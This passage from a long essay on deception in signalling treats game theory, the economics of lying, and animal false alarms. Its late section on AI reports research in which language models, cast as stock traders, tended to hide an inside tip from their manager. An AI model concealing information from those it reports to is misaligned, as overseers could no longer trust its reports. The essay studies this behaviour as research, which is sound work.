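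On Artiga and Paternotte's account, as on Birch's, established mimicry is deceptive. They hold that the *Photuris* flash is deceptive because its function is to put the male in the same state as a real *Photinus* female would, and that state is false when no such female is there. On this view, what the male has come to expect matters only if it changes what that state represents. If an adapted male's state represented "mate or predator", it would be true whether a mate or a predator had flashed, and the problem that troubled Fallis and Lewis would return.

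### Do liars win in the long run?

How long a deceptive signal lasts depends partly on how fast senders and receivers adapt. *When Less is More* (Vieira and Fontanari, 2025) studies this in a game with fully opposed interests. A sender sees the result of a coin toss and reports it truthfully or lies. The receiver either believes the report or assumes the opposite. The sender gains b_s if the receiver guesses wrong and loses c_s if the receiver guesses right. The receiver gains b_r for a right guess and loses c_r for a wrong one.

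| | Receiver believes | Receiver disbelieves |
|---|---|---|
| Sender lies | b_s, −c_r | −c_s, b_r |
| Sender tells the truth | −c_s, b_r | b_s, −c_r |

Let x be the share of liars among senders and y the share of believers among receivers. Apart from a common factor that sets the timescale, the replicator dynamics are

rate of change of x = (b_s + c_s) × x(1 − x)(2y − 1)

rate of change of y = −(b_r + c_r) × y(1 − y)(2x − 1)

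Lying spreads while more than half of receivers believe, and belief declines while more than half of senders lie. In very large populations, this makes the shares of liars and believers cycle endlessly around one half. For example, if the stakes are equal and the population starts with 50% of senders lying and 10% of receivers believing, the share of liars swings between 10% and 90% and averages 50% over a full cycle.

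When nine senders in ten lie, their lies don't misinform in the sense that depends on current probabilities. A report of heads makes tails 90% likely, so a lie makes the truth more probable and the occasional true report makes it less probable. Reports that misinform always come from whichever group of senders is in the minority. The lies can still do damage if receivers adjust slowly, and at times in these cycles most senders lie and most receivers still believe them.

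Real populations are finite, so Vieira and Fontanari also simulated populations of up to 1,000 senders and 1,000 receivers. At each step, one sender and one receiver play the game, and each compares its payoff with that of another randomly chosen player in the same role. If the other player did better, it may copy that player's strategy, with a probability proportional to the difference in payoffs. Vieira and Fontanari estimated the chance of each outcome from 100,000 runs per setting, and checked the results for smaller populations by solving equations for the same process.

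The cycles don't last. Chance eventually removes one strategy from each role, after an average time that grows in proportion to the size of the population. If liars and believers each start at one half, then by the symmetry of the game half of all runs end with nothing but liars and half with nothing but truth-tellers. Whether the senders or the receivers win depends on the ratio of their stakes:

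γ = (b_r + c_r) / (b_s + c_s)

In large populations, receivers almost always win if γ is below 1 and senders almost always win if it is above 1. The side with less at stake wins, because the other side evolves faster and settles on a single strategy first. If senders have twice as much at stake (γ = 0.5), for example, they always copy a more successful player when they meet one, while receivers do so only half the time. Once the senders have all become liars or all become truthful, the receivers have time to respond by becoming disbelievers or believers, respectively.

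In smaller populations, a strategy can even benefit from starting out rare. When receivers have very little at stake and only 10% of them believe the message, the large share of disbelievers gives honest senders an advantage. Truth-tellers quickly take over among the senders, and believers then take over among the receivers. This effect fades as populations grow.

Vieira and Fontanari suggest that their results favour subtle, low-risk manipulation over high-stakes deception, and they mention fake accounts and emotional content on social media. The model supports this only loosely. It has no honest senders who share the receivers' interests, as *Photinus* females do, and players can only copy strategies that someone is already using. The second restriction determines how the runs end. In a population of liars and believers, a receiver who disbelieved would win every time and others would soon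 copy it, but the model cannot produce one. So every sender keeps lying, and every receiver still guesses heads when told heads, even though a report of heads now always means tails.

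## How do economists separate lying from deceiving?

Economists judge lying by the meaning of the words and deception by what the receiver comes to believe. Suppose every sender calls heads "tails" and tails "heads". A receiver who knows this can work out each coin toss from the report, so every report is a lie but none deceives this receiver. *Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2020) proposes definitions of both terms.

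### What counts as a lie

In Sobel's model, some messages have an accepted meaning, which is that the state belongs to a particular set. Such a message is true if the actual state is in that set and a lie if it isn't. It is the whole truth if the set contains only the actual state. When a die shows four, "six" is a lie, "an even number" is true, and "four" is the whole truth.

Whether a statement is a lie does not depend on the speaker's purpose or the listener's reaction, so most ironic remarks count as lies. A large bet on a weak poker hand is not a lie, and neither is a firefly's flash, because these signals have no accepted meaning.

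Whether a statement is a lie depends on what the sender believes the state to be, so someone who misreads the die and reports the wrong number hasn't lied. Sobel finds support for this in an experiment by Linda Coleman and Paul Kay. They wrote eight stories covering every combination of three features: the statement is false, the speaker believes it is false, and the speaker means to deceive. The four stories people most often classed as lies were those in which the speaker believed the statement was false.

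### What counts as deception

Deception depends on how the sender expects the receiver to interpret each available message. Let μ(state | m) be the probability that, by the sender's model of the receiver, the receiver will give a state after message m. The message m is deceptive if there is another message n, which leaves the actual state possible, such that

μ(· | m) = p × μ(· | n) + (1 − p) × ρ

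Here p is at least 0 and less than 1, and ρ is a probability distribution that assigns zero probability to the actual state. The belief after m is therefore a mix of the belief after n and a belief that rules out the actual state.

Suppose a vet knows that a horse has an infection. The table shows the probabilities the vet expects the owner to assign after each of four possible remarks.

| Remark | Infection | Allergy | Poisoning | Deceptive? |
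|---|---|---|---|---|
| A plain account | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | No |
| A hint at allergy | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.20 | Yes |
| A shrug | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.30 | Yes, strongly |
| "It isn't poisoning" | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0 | No |

The belief after the hint is half the belief after the plain account plus half of (0, 0.8, 0.2), so the hint is deceptive. The shrug also halves the probability of infection, but it keeps allergy and poisoning in the same three-to-two proportion. Sobel calls the shrug *strong deception* because the plain account would have moved the owner from the shrug's belief straight towards the truth.

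The last remark leaves the owner less sure of infection than the plain account would. It still isn't deceptive, because mixing error into a belief can't rule out poisoning.

To identify deception, Skyrms compares the receiver's probabilities after a signal with those before it. Sobel instead compares them with the probabilities another message would have produced, so the receiver's earlier beliefs play no part. Sobel avoids using earlier beliefs because doing so could count a message as deceptive even if the receiver ignored it, or leave the sender with no honest option.

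This changes the verdict on Skyrms's mating game, in which terrestrial and amphibious females share a signal and aquatic females have their own. If these are the only two signals, the shared one doesn't deceive by Sobel's definition, since the other would lead the male to rule out the female's real type. But there could also be a third signal that no female sends, but that a male would take as proof that she is amphibious. An amphibious female who sends the shared signal would then deceive him, because she could have revealed her exact type.

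Both players behave exactly as before and get the same payoffs, so whether this counts as deception depends entirely on how the male would respond to a signal he never receives. We often have a good idea of how a person would have taken a franker statement, but there may be no way to find out how an animal would have responded.

### Harmless lies and misleading truths

Sobel's main example of a lie that deceives nobody is puffery. Sellers exaggerate the quality of their goods and referees exaggerate the abilities of job candidates, but readers who expect this can correct for it, as the boss does with the inflated sales forecasts.

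A truth can deceive if it earns trust that the speaker doesn't deserve. In an earlier model by Sobel, a sender whose interests oppose the receiver's tells the truth at first to exploit the receiver later. Suppose an adviser is equally likely to be a friend or an enemy. Friends always tell the truth, and enemies tell it half the time on minor matters. When the receiver checks a report and finds it true, the probability that the adviser is a friend rises to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.25), or 2/3. A false report would have exposed the enemy, so the enemy's true report leaves the receiver with a less accurate belief about the adviser's loyalty than a lie would have.

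### When deception can happen

Deception requires a receiver whose beliefs depend on the message. If the receiver would believe the same thing after every message, no message can leave those beliefs less accurate than another would. Lying to someone who pays no attention is therefore not deception.

A sender can also always avoid deceiving by choosing a message that gives the actual state at least as high a probability as any other available message does. Such a message can't be deceptive, because a message is deceptive only if another one would give the actual state a higher probability.

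Deception can nevertheless occur in equilibrium if the sender has private information. Suppose two poker players each put £1 in the pot, and one of them gets a hand that is equally likely to be strong or weak. If that player doesn't bet, a strong hand wins £1 and a weak hand loses £1. If the player bets another £1, the opponent can fold and lose £1, or call and either win £2 against a weak hand or lose £2 against a strong one.

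At equilibrium, the player bets on every strong hand and a third of the weak ones, and the opponent calls two thirds of the bets. With a weak hand, the player loses an average of £1 whether they bluff or not. After a bet, the probability of a strong hand is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.17), or 3/4, and the opponent loses an average of £1 whether they call or fold. So neither player can do better by changing only their own strategy.

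A bluff is deceptive here because not betting would have revealed the weak hand. The opponent knows exactly how often the player bluffs, but not whether this bet is a bluff. By Sobel's definition, the bluff deceives even if the opponent calls, because the definition depends on what the opponent believes, not on how the opponent responds.

Some economists deny that deception can occur at equilibrium. Eilat and Neeman (2023), in *Communication with endogenous deception costs*, hold that a sender deceives only by departing from the strategy that the receiver expects. Their main example has two states, which can be pictured as a good project, with probability 1/3, and a bad one. The receiver accepts the project if it is at least 1/2 likely to be good, and the sender always wants it accepted. Suppose the sender recommends every good project and half of the bad ones. A recommended project is then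 good with probability exactly 1/2, so the receiver accepts it.

By Sobel's definition, recommending a bad project is deceptive because the sender could have revealed that it was bad. By Eilat and Neeman's, it isn't deceptive if the sender's strategy called for a recommendation this time. Their definition captures breaches of established practice but, like McWhirter's, implies that sentinel birds don't deceive their companions if their current rate of false alarms is normal.

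### When deception does damage

Sobel treats harm as a possible consequence of deception and calls it *damage*. A message is damaging if another message would have led the receiver to an act with a higher payoff in the actual state. If the sender and receiver have identical payoffs, no message used at equilibrium is damaging, because the sender would gain by replacing a damaging message.

Whether a deceptive message does damage depends on the receiver's decision. Suppose the horse's owner can pay for only one treatment, and the right treatment is worth 1 whatever the cause. The owner treats the infection and gets 1 after hearing the plain account, but treats the allergy and gets nothing after hearing the hint at allergy.

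"It isn't poisoning" also leads this owner to treat the allergy. But for a second owner, the right treatment might be worth 2 for an infection, 1 for an allergy and 6 for poisoning. After the plain account, the second owner treats poisoning, which has the highest average payoff (1.2), and gets nothing. After "It isn't poisoning", the second owner treats the infection, which now has the highest average payoff (0.8), and gets 2. The remark harms one owner and helps another, which is a reason not to count it as deceptive.

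The hint at allergy can't help an owner who faces a choice of this kind, with one right act for each state, but it can help with other decisions. Suppose a single drug has a payoff of 1 for an infected horse, 2 for an allergic one and −6 for a poisoned one. After the plain account, the drug's average payoff is −0.1, so the owner refuses it. After the hint, the average is 0.15, so the owner accepts the drug and the infected horse benefits. Only strong deception, like the shrug, can never lead to a better act than the message it replaces, whatever the decision.

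*On the Relation Between Damage and Deception* (Sobel, 2023) extends this into a family of definitions, each paired with a kind of decision. A belief is worse by one of these definitions exactly when it harms some receivers facing decisions of the paired kind and helps none of them. The table gives four of the pairs.

| What makes one belief worse than another | Matching decisions |
|---|---|
| It lies further from the truth on a straight line | All decisions |
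| It makes false states more likely relative to the truth, and none less likely | One right act for each state, such as which product to buy |
| It gives a lower probability to the right answer | A yes-or-no choice, such as whether to buy |
| It gives a lower probability to the actual state | Dividing a stake among the states, with logarithmic payoffs |

The last row uses the same comparison as the logarithmic score. Fallis and Lewis left open which measure of misinformation to use, and the choice would then depend on what is known about the receiver's decision. Sobel (2024) describes the same project in *On the Relationship Between Damage and Deception*.

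Sobel applies the approach to advertising. Kellogg cited a study to claim that children who ate Frosted Mini-Wheats were 20% more attentive than children who skipped breakfast. The US Federal Trade Commission argued that the claim was misleading though not literally false, since half the children in the study had shown no improvement. In Sobel's terms, the deception was the inflated impression of the cereal's benefits, and the damage was buying too much of it. The Commission's own definition requires a practice to have a material effect on consumers, which suits its job of protecting them.

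### The sender's belief as the standard

Sobel keeps only misinformation from Skyrms's three components, and measures it differently. On his definition, a message can deceive even if it is sent only once. Deception also doesn't require the sender to gain or the receiver to lose, so a doctor can deceive a dying patient out of kindness. But the sender must have a model of how the receiver will interpret messages, which neither Skyrms nor the biologists require.

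The two approaches also exclude honest mistakes in different ways. Skyrms relies on the sender's benefit, which Fallis and Lewis explain by a mechanism that keeps misleading signals in use, while Sobel relies on what the sender believes. A sentinel bird that mistakes a pigeon for a hawk and calls moves its companion's belief towards its own, so it doesn't deceive the companion. A sentinel that sees a clear sky and calls anyway moves its companion's belief away from its own. Sobel's test needs no history or average payoffs, and an honest mistake is still not deception if it happens to bring the sentinel food.

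The same standard gives an odd result when the sender is wrong about the facts. Suppose a dealer sells a painting as genuine while believing it is a fake, and it turns out to be genuine. The dealer has lied and sent a deceptive message, although the buyer's belief is true. Sobel accepts that a sender can intend to deceive and fail in this way.

The formal definition is also very broad. Sobel describes deception informally as a deliberate attempt to induce incorrect beliefs, but the formal definition requires only that a better message was available. A vet who leaves out details to save time could meet it. Sobel acknowledges that the definition may count too much as deception.

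We can extend the definition to animals by replacing the sender's model with the receiver's actual probabilities, and the sender's beliefs with what its senses register. This gives a new answer about fireflies. After a mating flash, an adapted male's probabilities are 2/3 for a mate and 1/3 for a predator. If the predator could have given a flash that males recognised as a predator's, her mating flash is deceptive no matter how common mimicry has become. If her only alternative was to stay dark, it isn't deceptive, because the flash correctly rules out an empty patch.

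### Separate costs for lying and deceiving

Some people will lie to avoid deceiving someone. In *Deception Aversion*, Elmshauser, Friedman and Jo (2025) found many such people in a laboratory game and estimated that 30% of their subjects were averse to deceiving. The law also separates the two, since a court can punish perjury without proof that anyone believed the lie. In *Truth and Deception*, Bertomeu and Cheynel (2026) built a model in which lying and deceiving have separate costs.

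Suppose a manager reports on an employee's ability and wants head office to think highly of the employee. The manager has private evidence s about the ability θ, but must report on an official scale that doesn't capture it exactly. By the rules of the scale, the truthful report would be s + x, where x is a distortion that the manager can see and head office can't. For example, the scale may count a qualification that has little to do with the job. If the manager reports r, the manager's payoff is

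P(r) − (c/2) × (r − s − x)² − (e/2) × (P(r) − E(θ | s))²

P(r) is head office's estimate of the ability after the report, so the first term is the manager's reward for a favourable impression. The second term is the lying cost, which grows with the distance between the report and the truthful one. The third term is the deception cost, which grows with the distance between head office's estimate and the manager's own, E(θ | s). The numbers c and e scale the two costs.

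The deception cost doesn't depend on the employee's actual ability. If the manager estimates the ability at 1 based on the evidence and head office also ends up at 1, the deception cost is zero even if the true ability is −1. A candid but ill-informed manager therefore incurs no deception cost, and the model, like Sobel's definition, doesn't count honest mistakes as deception.

Bertomeu and Cheynel look for an equilibrium in which head office raises its estimate by a fixed amount β for each extra point in the report. They call β the *sensitivity*. It is the positive solution of

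eβ² + (cΔ − eλ)β − c = 0

Here λ is the share of the variance in the manager's evidence that comes from real differences in ability, and Δ is the variance of truthful reports divided by the variance of ability. Suppose the manager knows the ability exactly, so λ is 1. Let ability and the scale's distortion each have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, which makes Δ equal to 2. With a lying cost of 1, the equation becomes

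eβ² + (2 − e)β − 1 = 0

The table gives the results for three deception costs.

| | e = 0 | e = 1 | e = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity β | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| Average exaggeration | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| Share of the distortion that the manager passes on | 100% | 72% | 28% |
| Variance of ability, given the report | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.05 |
| Manager's average lying cost | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
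| Manager's average deception cost | 0 | 0.14 | 0.11 |

With no deception cost, the manager reports s + x plus a constant exaggeration. Half of the variation in reports comes from the scale's distortion, so head office counts each extra point as only half a point of ability. A deception cost gives the manager a reason to remove some of the distortion, because the distortion moves head office's estimate away from what the manager knows. The reports then become more informative about ability, so head office responds to them more strongly.

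That stronger response makes exaggeration more rewarding. Adding a point to the report raises head office's estimate by β, while the lying cost of the extra point is c times the current exaggeration. The deception cost doesn't restrain the average exaggeration, because head office expects that exaggeration and subtracts it. The manager therefore exaggerates by β/c on average, which equals β when c is 1.

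The model also produces harmless lies and misleading truths. Suppose the deception cost is 4, the employee's ability is 0, and the scale happens to have no distortion. The truthful report is 0, but head office expects an exaggeration of 0.81, so a report of 0 would lead it to estimate the employee's ability at 0.81 × (0 − 0.81), or about −0.65. A report of 0.81 is untrue but leads head office to the correct estimate of 0.

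Some errors remain because the manager doesn't remove all of the distortion. If the distortion favours this employee by one point, head office overestimates the employee's ability by 0.22, and if it disfavours the employee by one point, head office underestimates that ability by the same amount. The manager's deception cost is the same in both cases, but only the overestimate helps the manager and so could count as deception by Skyrms's definition.

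Raising the lying cost has the opposite effect. It reduces exaggeration but keeps the report closer to the imperfect scale, so head office learns less. With the deception cost held at 4, cutting the lying cost from 1 to 0.1 brings the remaining variance below 0.001 but raises the average exaggeration to about 9.8. As the lying cost approaches zero, head office learns close to everything the manager knows, while the exaggeration and the manager's total costs grow without limit. At exactly zero, straight-line reports of this kind carry no information, because nothing ties them to the scale.

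Bertomeu and Cheynel therefore favour high penalties for deception with some tolerance for lying. In this example, as the deception cost grows, the manager's total costs are lowest with a lying cost of 1, and that lowest total approaches 1. A joint penalty can do better by punishing an untrue report more heavily if it misleads and more lightly if it doesn't. With suitable penalties of this kind, head office can learn almost everything the manager knows while the manager's average costs fall close to zero.

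## How can an observer tell deception from error?

An observer who hears a monkey give a false alarm call can't see what the monkey thinks it saw, or what has kept such calls in use. But deceptive calls persist because they mislead, while mistakes have other causes, so the two should follow different patterns. Deceptive calls should be more common when fooling the receiver would benefit the caller, and they should become rarer if receivers stop responding. The caller should also behave as though it knows there is no predator.

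Suppose that when no hawk is around, a sentinel bird gives a false alarm on 2% of occasions when its companion has found nothing, and on 10% when its companion has good food. If pigeons fly past equally often in both cases, mistaking pigeons for hawks can't explain the difference. If the companion learns to ignore the calls, the false-alarm rate when it has food should fall back towards 2%, because only the mistakes will continue. An observer can also watch what the sentinel does next, since it should go to the food after a deceptive call and flee after a mistaken one.

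Stress is harder to exclude than misperception, because competing for food can itself be stressful.

| | The caller mistakes something for a predator | Stress triggers the call | The call persists because it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| More false calls when they would pay? | No | Yes, if contests are stressful | Yes |
| Fewer once receivers ignore them? | No | Only if the stress falls too | Yes, given time |
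| Caller acts as if there is no predator? | No | Yes | Usually |

Useless signals fade faster in some species than in others. A monkey that learns from experience might stop making a useless call within days, but fireflies with an inherited flash would take generations to lose it. Honest callers may also call less when nobody listens, so observers should check whether false alarms decline faster than true ones.

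### Capuchins and bananas

The banana experiment that Skyrms and Barrett cite comes from Wheeler's *Monkeys crying wolf?* (2009). Between May 2005 and December 2006, Wheeler studied a group of 23 to 28 tufted capuchins in Iguazú National Park, Argentina. As the group approached a site, the researchers spread bananas over one to six platforms hanging from trees. One or two observers then each followed a single monkey until the bananas were gone. The 321 experiments produced 499 follows and 45 hours of observation.

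Capuchins give a call known as a hiccup when they see a cat or a snake. In serious danger they give at least two in quick succession, while a monkey merely at risk of falling usually gives one. Wheeler counted only bouts of two or more hiccups within three seconds, and observers recorded 60. Wheeler excluded 4 that could have been reactions to a threat on the ground, 15 that followed another monkey's alarm, and 16 by monkeys under attack from group members, and classified the other 25 as deceptive.

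To guard against threats that the observers had missed, Wheeler treated a call as a response to danger if the caller also fled, made a threat display or suddenly looked at the ground. This removes most misperceptions, but it also means that the remaining callers were bound to look calm. Better evidence comes from who gave the 25 calls and where, which played no part in selecting them:

- Subordinate monkeys gave 24 of the 25. In the first 20 follows of each monkey, seven of eight subordinates gave a deceptive call and none of four dominants did.
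- Eight monkeys called more often when the food was on one to three platforms, where dominant monkeys could guard it more easily. Two called more often when it was on four to six, and one showed no difference.
- The caller was within two metres of a platform with food for 20 of the 25 calls, although callers spent only 43% of their time that close.

Misperception doesn't predict this pattern. A monkey that mistakes branches for snakes should make the same mistake away from the food, and dominant monkeys should make it too. But one of Wheeler's predictions failed, since the calls were no more common when there was less food.

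The callers' behavior after calling also fits deception. Of the seven that probably got more food, four moved onto a platform that others had just left, and three were already on one and kept eating.

Wheeler could not rule out stress as the cause of the false alarms. A low-ranking monkey near food guarded by a dominant one has the most to gain from a false alarm, but it is probably also under the most stress. Earlier research found that captive capuchins with high levels of the stress hormone cortisol gave these calls more often. Moran (2017) summarises a follow-up study by Wheeler and others, in which captive monkeys that gave alarm calls showed more anxiety. The researchers concluded that anxiety was necessary for the call but not enough to explain it. Moran adds that the monkeys probably don't set out to trick each other, and that emotion and perhaps learned associations drive the calls.

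Wheeler also suggests that a monkey might learn to call near food after one such call brought it a banana. That wouldn't require understanding what other monkeys believe.

Stress or learning could explain the calls without an intention to deceive, but the calls could still be deceptive in the sense that Skyrms and the biologists use. If anxious monkeys call near food partly because calling has cleared platforms in the past, the call is deceptive whatever the monkey feels. If they call only because anxiety usually accompanies real danger, the food is an accidental benefit. An experiment could separate these possibilities by locking the bananas in a box for some trials, so that the contest was just as tense but clearing the platform wouldn't get the caller any food.

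The number of deceptive calls also depends on how researchers classify calls by monkeys under attack. Wheeler left these out to be cautious, although the calls often end the attack. A later paper on capuchins, *Proximate Factors Underpinning Receiver Responses to Deceptive False Alarm Calls*, includes them. Applying that rule to Wheeler's 60 bouts would raise the count from 25 to 41.

The study couldn't show whether false alarms become less common when they stop working, because they still worked: other monkeys fled after false alarms nearly twice as often as after recordings of real ones. Wheeler suggests that losing some banana harms a monkey much less than ignoring a real cat.

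In *Do golden snub-nosed monkeys use deceptive alarm calls during competition for food?*, Wang, Kong and colleagues (2023) filmed another species with ten cameras around a feeding site. They too found deceptive alarms, mostly from adult females. The other monkeys responded more often when competition was high, and Wang and colleagues found no direct evidence that receivers had a defence against the deception.

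### Drongos and their victims

According to National Geographic's *The bird that cries hawk*, the ornithologist Tom Flower spent eleven months in the Kalahari following 50 fork-tailed drongos with coloured rings. The drongos spent about 1% of their time following meerkats and about a quarter following pied babblers. Food stolen from these two species supplied about a quarter of the drongos' calories, and about half of the thefts involved a false alarm.

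According to a University of Cape Town account of Flower's research, drongos steal food by attacking as well as by giving false alarms. They gave false alarms most often when the food was small and its owner was a larger species that could defend it. In playback experiments, false alarms alerted babblers and meerkats as effectively as the alarms drongos give in response to real predators.

Misperception doesn't explain why drongos would see imaginary hawks mainly when a larger animal is holding a small piece of food, or why they would then go after the food instead of taking cover. Stress might make a drongo call more beside a large rival, but it wouldn't easily explain which alarm the drongo chooses.

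Drongos mimic other species' alarms, and their choice of alarm matters because receivers learn. The summary of *Deception by flexible alarm mimicry in an African bird* (2015) reports that target species respond less when a false alarm is repeated but keep responding when it varies. In a playback experiment described in a later National Geographic report, babblers ignored the same type of alarm by the third time they heard it, but fled if the third alarm was a different species' call. Flower's team also followed 42 drongos through 151 repeated attempts to rob the same target and found that the birds often changed their alarm between attempts.

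An observer who counted only total false alarms might therefore see no decline and wrongly conclude that the drongos didn't depend on the receivers' response. To test for fading here, the observer has to count each type of alarm separately.

Even so, the drongo studies don't show whether the birds intend to mislead or have simply learned which sounds bring food, and they don't measure natural selection directly. Birch, who uses the drongo as a standard example of biological deception, writes only that selection has "presumably" maintained its false alarms.

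Some receivers take account of who is calling. Neighbouring Siberian jays intrude on a territory and give false warnings to get at food. Cunha and Griesser (2021), in *Who do you trust?*, played recorded warnings to breeders, which fled sooner and stayed away longer when the caller was a former group member than when it was a neighbour or a stranger. A further study could test whether neighbours give fewer false warnings to breeders that ignore them.

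### Experiments with people

In a laboratory game, the experimenter tells the sender the state, so the sender rarely misperceives it. The sender's intent is harder to determine, because people can mislead with the truth and lie about their motives.

Blazquiz-Pulido, Polonio and Bilancini (2024), in *Who's the deceiver?*, recruited 593 senders and 593 receivers in the United States for an online experiment. Each sender saw that option A paid the receiver more and option B paid the sender more. The sender told the receiver which option would earn the receiver more, and the receiver, who knew nothing else about the payments, chose one.

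Senders lied more often when they stood to gain more. When the receiver would lose 10 points by choosing option B, 35% of senders lied if they would gain 1 point and 60% lied if they would gain 10. Senders also lied more often when the receiver would lose less. When the sender would gain 1 point and the receiver would lose 1, 50% lied.

In an older method, the economist Matthias Sutter identifies deceivers by asking senders which option they expect the receiver to choose. He counts senders who expect option B as deceivers even if their message was true, because they may have told the truth expecting the receiver to distrust it. Blazquiz-Pulido and colleagues suspected that some senders would hide their motives when answering, so they added a second game with the same payments, in which the message determined the option instead of the receiver. Half of the participants played this game first.

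| First message | Receiver's expected choice | Second message | Senders | Deceiver by older method? | Deceiver by new method? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | A | True | 177 | No | No |
| True | A | False | 56 | No | Yes |
| True | B | True | 27 | Yes | No |
| True | B | False | 41 | Yes | Yes |
| False | A | True | 18 | No | No |
| False | A | False | 51 | No | Yes |
| False | B | True | 36 | Yes | Yes |
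| False | B | False | 187 | Yes | Yes |

The new method identifies 371 deceivers, or 63% of senders, compared with 291 (49%) by the older method. It excludes 27 people who told the truth in both games but doubted that the receiver would believe them, and adds 51 who lied in both games but claimed to expect the receiver to choose the better option anyway.

The 56 senders who told the truth, said they expected the receiver to believe it, and then took the money in the second game are less clearly deceivers. Blazquiz-Pulido and colleagues think most of them secretly hoped the receiver would distrust them. But some may have been unsure what the receiver would do, and others may be willing to take money from someone but not to trick them into giving it up. Without this group, the share of deceivers drops to 53%, so the group accounts for most of the difference between the methods.

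The experiment also shows how far a receiver's beliefs can be from the probabilities that Skyrms's definition uses. Only 51% of the messages in the first game were true, so a false message reduced the probability of the truth only from 50% to 49%. Yet receivers estimated on average that about two thirds of messages were true, and 87% followed the advice. Measured by receivers' beliefs, the lies were much more misleading.

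Repeated games can reveal a sender's purpose without a questionnaire. In *An experiment on deception, reputation and trust* (Ettinger and Jehiel, 2021), a sender and receiver played 20 rounds together, and the fifth round counted for more than the others. Some senders always told the truth, while others had interests opposed to the receiver's. After each round, the receiver learned whether the sender had lied.

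About a quarter of the time, the opposed senders told the truth for four rounds and lied in the fifth. This is unlikely to be chance, because a sender who lied at a constant rate would produce that sequence at most 8% of the time, with the maximum at one lie in five rounds. The tactic also earned more on average than the other strategies senders used.

Most receivers were not cautious in the fifth round if the sender hadn't yet lied. Ettinger and Jehiel explain this by supposing that three quarters of the participants reasoned coarsely. For example, a receiver might assume that a hostile sender is equally likely to lie in every round. That receiver would take four true reports as strong evidence of a friendly sender, although a hostile sender waiting until the fifth round to lie would have sent the same four.

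*How to Lie If You Must* (2025) develops a computational model of deception and tests it with data from an online experiment. In the model, a false signal succeeds only if the receiver trusts the sender enough to accept it. Attempts to deceive easily damage that trust, but a sender can build it by being consistently honest and exploit it later. A sender who stops lying after losing the receiver's trust may therefore have reformed or may be preparing another lie, and an observer who stops watching too early can't tell which.

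### Errors that pay in AI systems

*AI Deception* (Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) applies a functional definition to AI. A system's output is deceptive if the receiver forms a belief that differs from the system's own, acts reasonably on it, and thereby benefits the system or could do so. A hallucination is unfounded output that doesn't benefit the system through the receiver's response, such as a reference that a language model invents because it lacks a real one. An invented reference that happens to please a user is still an error. Chen and colleagues call it deception only if such outputs become more likely when they benefit the system more, recur reliably in similar situations, and change what receivers believe and do. An observer using this definition doesn't have to establish what the system intends, but still has to establish what it believes.

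Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, objects that misleading output doesn't show where the strategy came from, even if it benefits the sender. Someone can deceive a listener by reading out a script that another person wrote. Shkolnikov gave two language models the role of a stock trader with an inside tip. Both preferred more strongly to hide the tip if their manager didn't already know about it, so the chance of misleading someone made a difference. But instructions to hide it had a much larger effect than a motive alone, and the models could also have learned concealment from their training data. The objection is more about who is responsible for the strategy than whether the output deceives, since a butcher's rigged scale misleads customers even though the strategy is the butcher's.

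### A single signal

Most of these tests compare rates, so an observer can learn little from them about any one signal. In the sentinel example, the sentinel gives 10 false alarms on 100 clear-sky occasions beside food, and misperception alone would produce about 2. If nothing else differs, about 8 of the 10 are deceptive, but an observer can't tell from the rates which 8, only that each false alarm has about an 80% chance of being deceptive.

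An observer can improve this estimate by watching what the sentinel does next. Suppose it goes straight to the food after 90% of its deceptive calls and after 10% of its mistakes, when it quickly realises that the hawk is a pigeon. Of the 10 calls, on average 7.2 will be deceptive and followed by a move to the food, and 0.2 will be mistakes followed by the same move. If the sentinel goes straight to the food, the probability that its call was deceptive is therefore 7.2 / 7.4, or 97%. The observer can only estimate these rates by watching many other calls, so someone who sees a bird call once and then eat can't make this calculation.

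Comparing rates also fails if the signal never varies. A stick insect looks like a twig whether or not a bird is near, so it can't send the signal more often when that would benefit the insect. Biologists would have to compare populations or species instead, for example by checking whether the resemblance is weaker where no birds hunt.

When a person lies only once, the best evidence is usually about what that person knew. If a car seller says that a car was never a taxi, but the seller's own records show that it was, the buyer has evidence of deception without knowing how often the seller lies. The records don't prove an intention to mislead, because the seller may have forgotten or confused two cars. A message to a colleague about hiding the car's history would be much stronger evidence. Observers of animals have no comparable evidence, so a monkey's only false alarm may remain impossible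 to classify even if they saw everything the monkey did.
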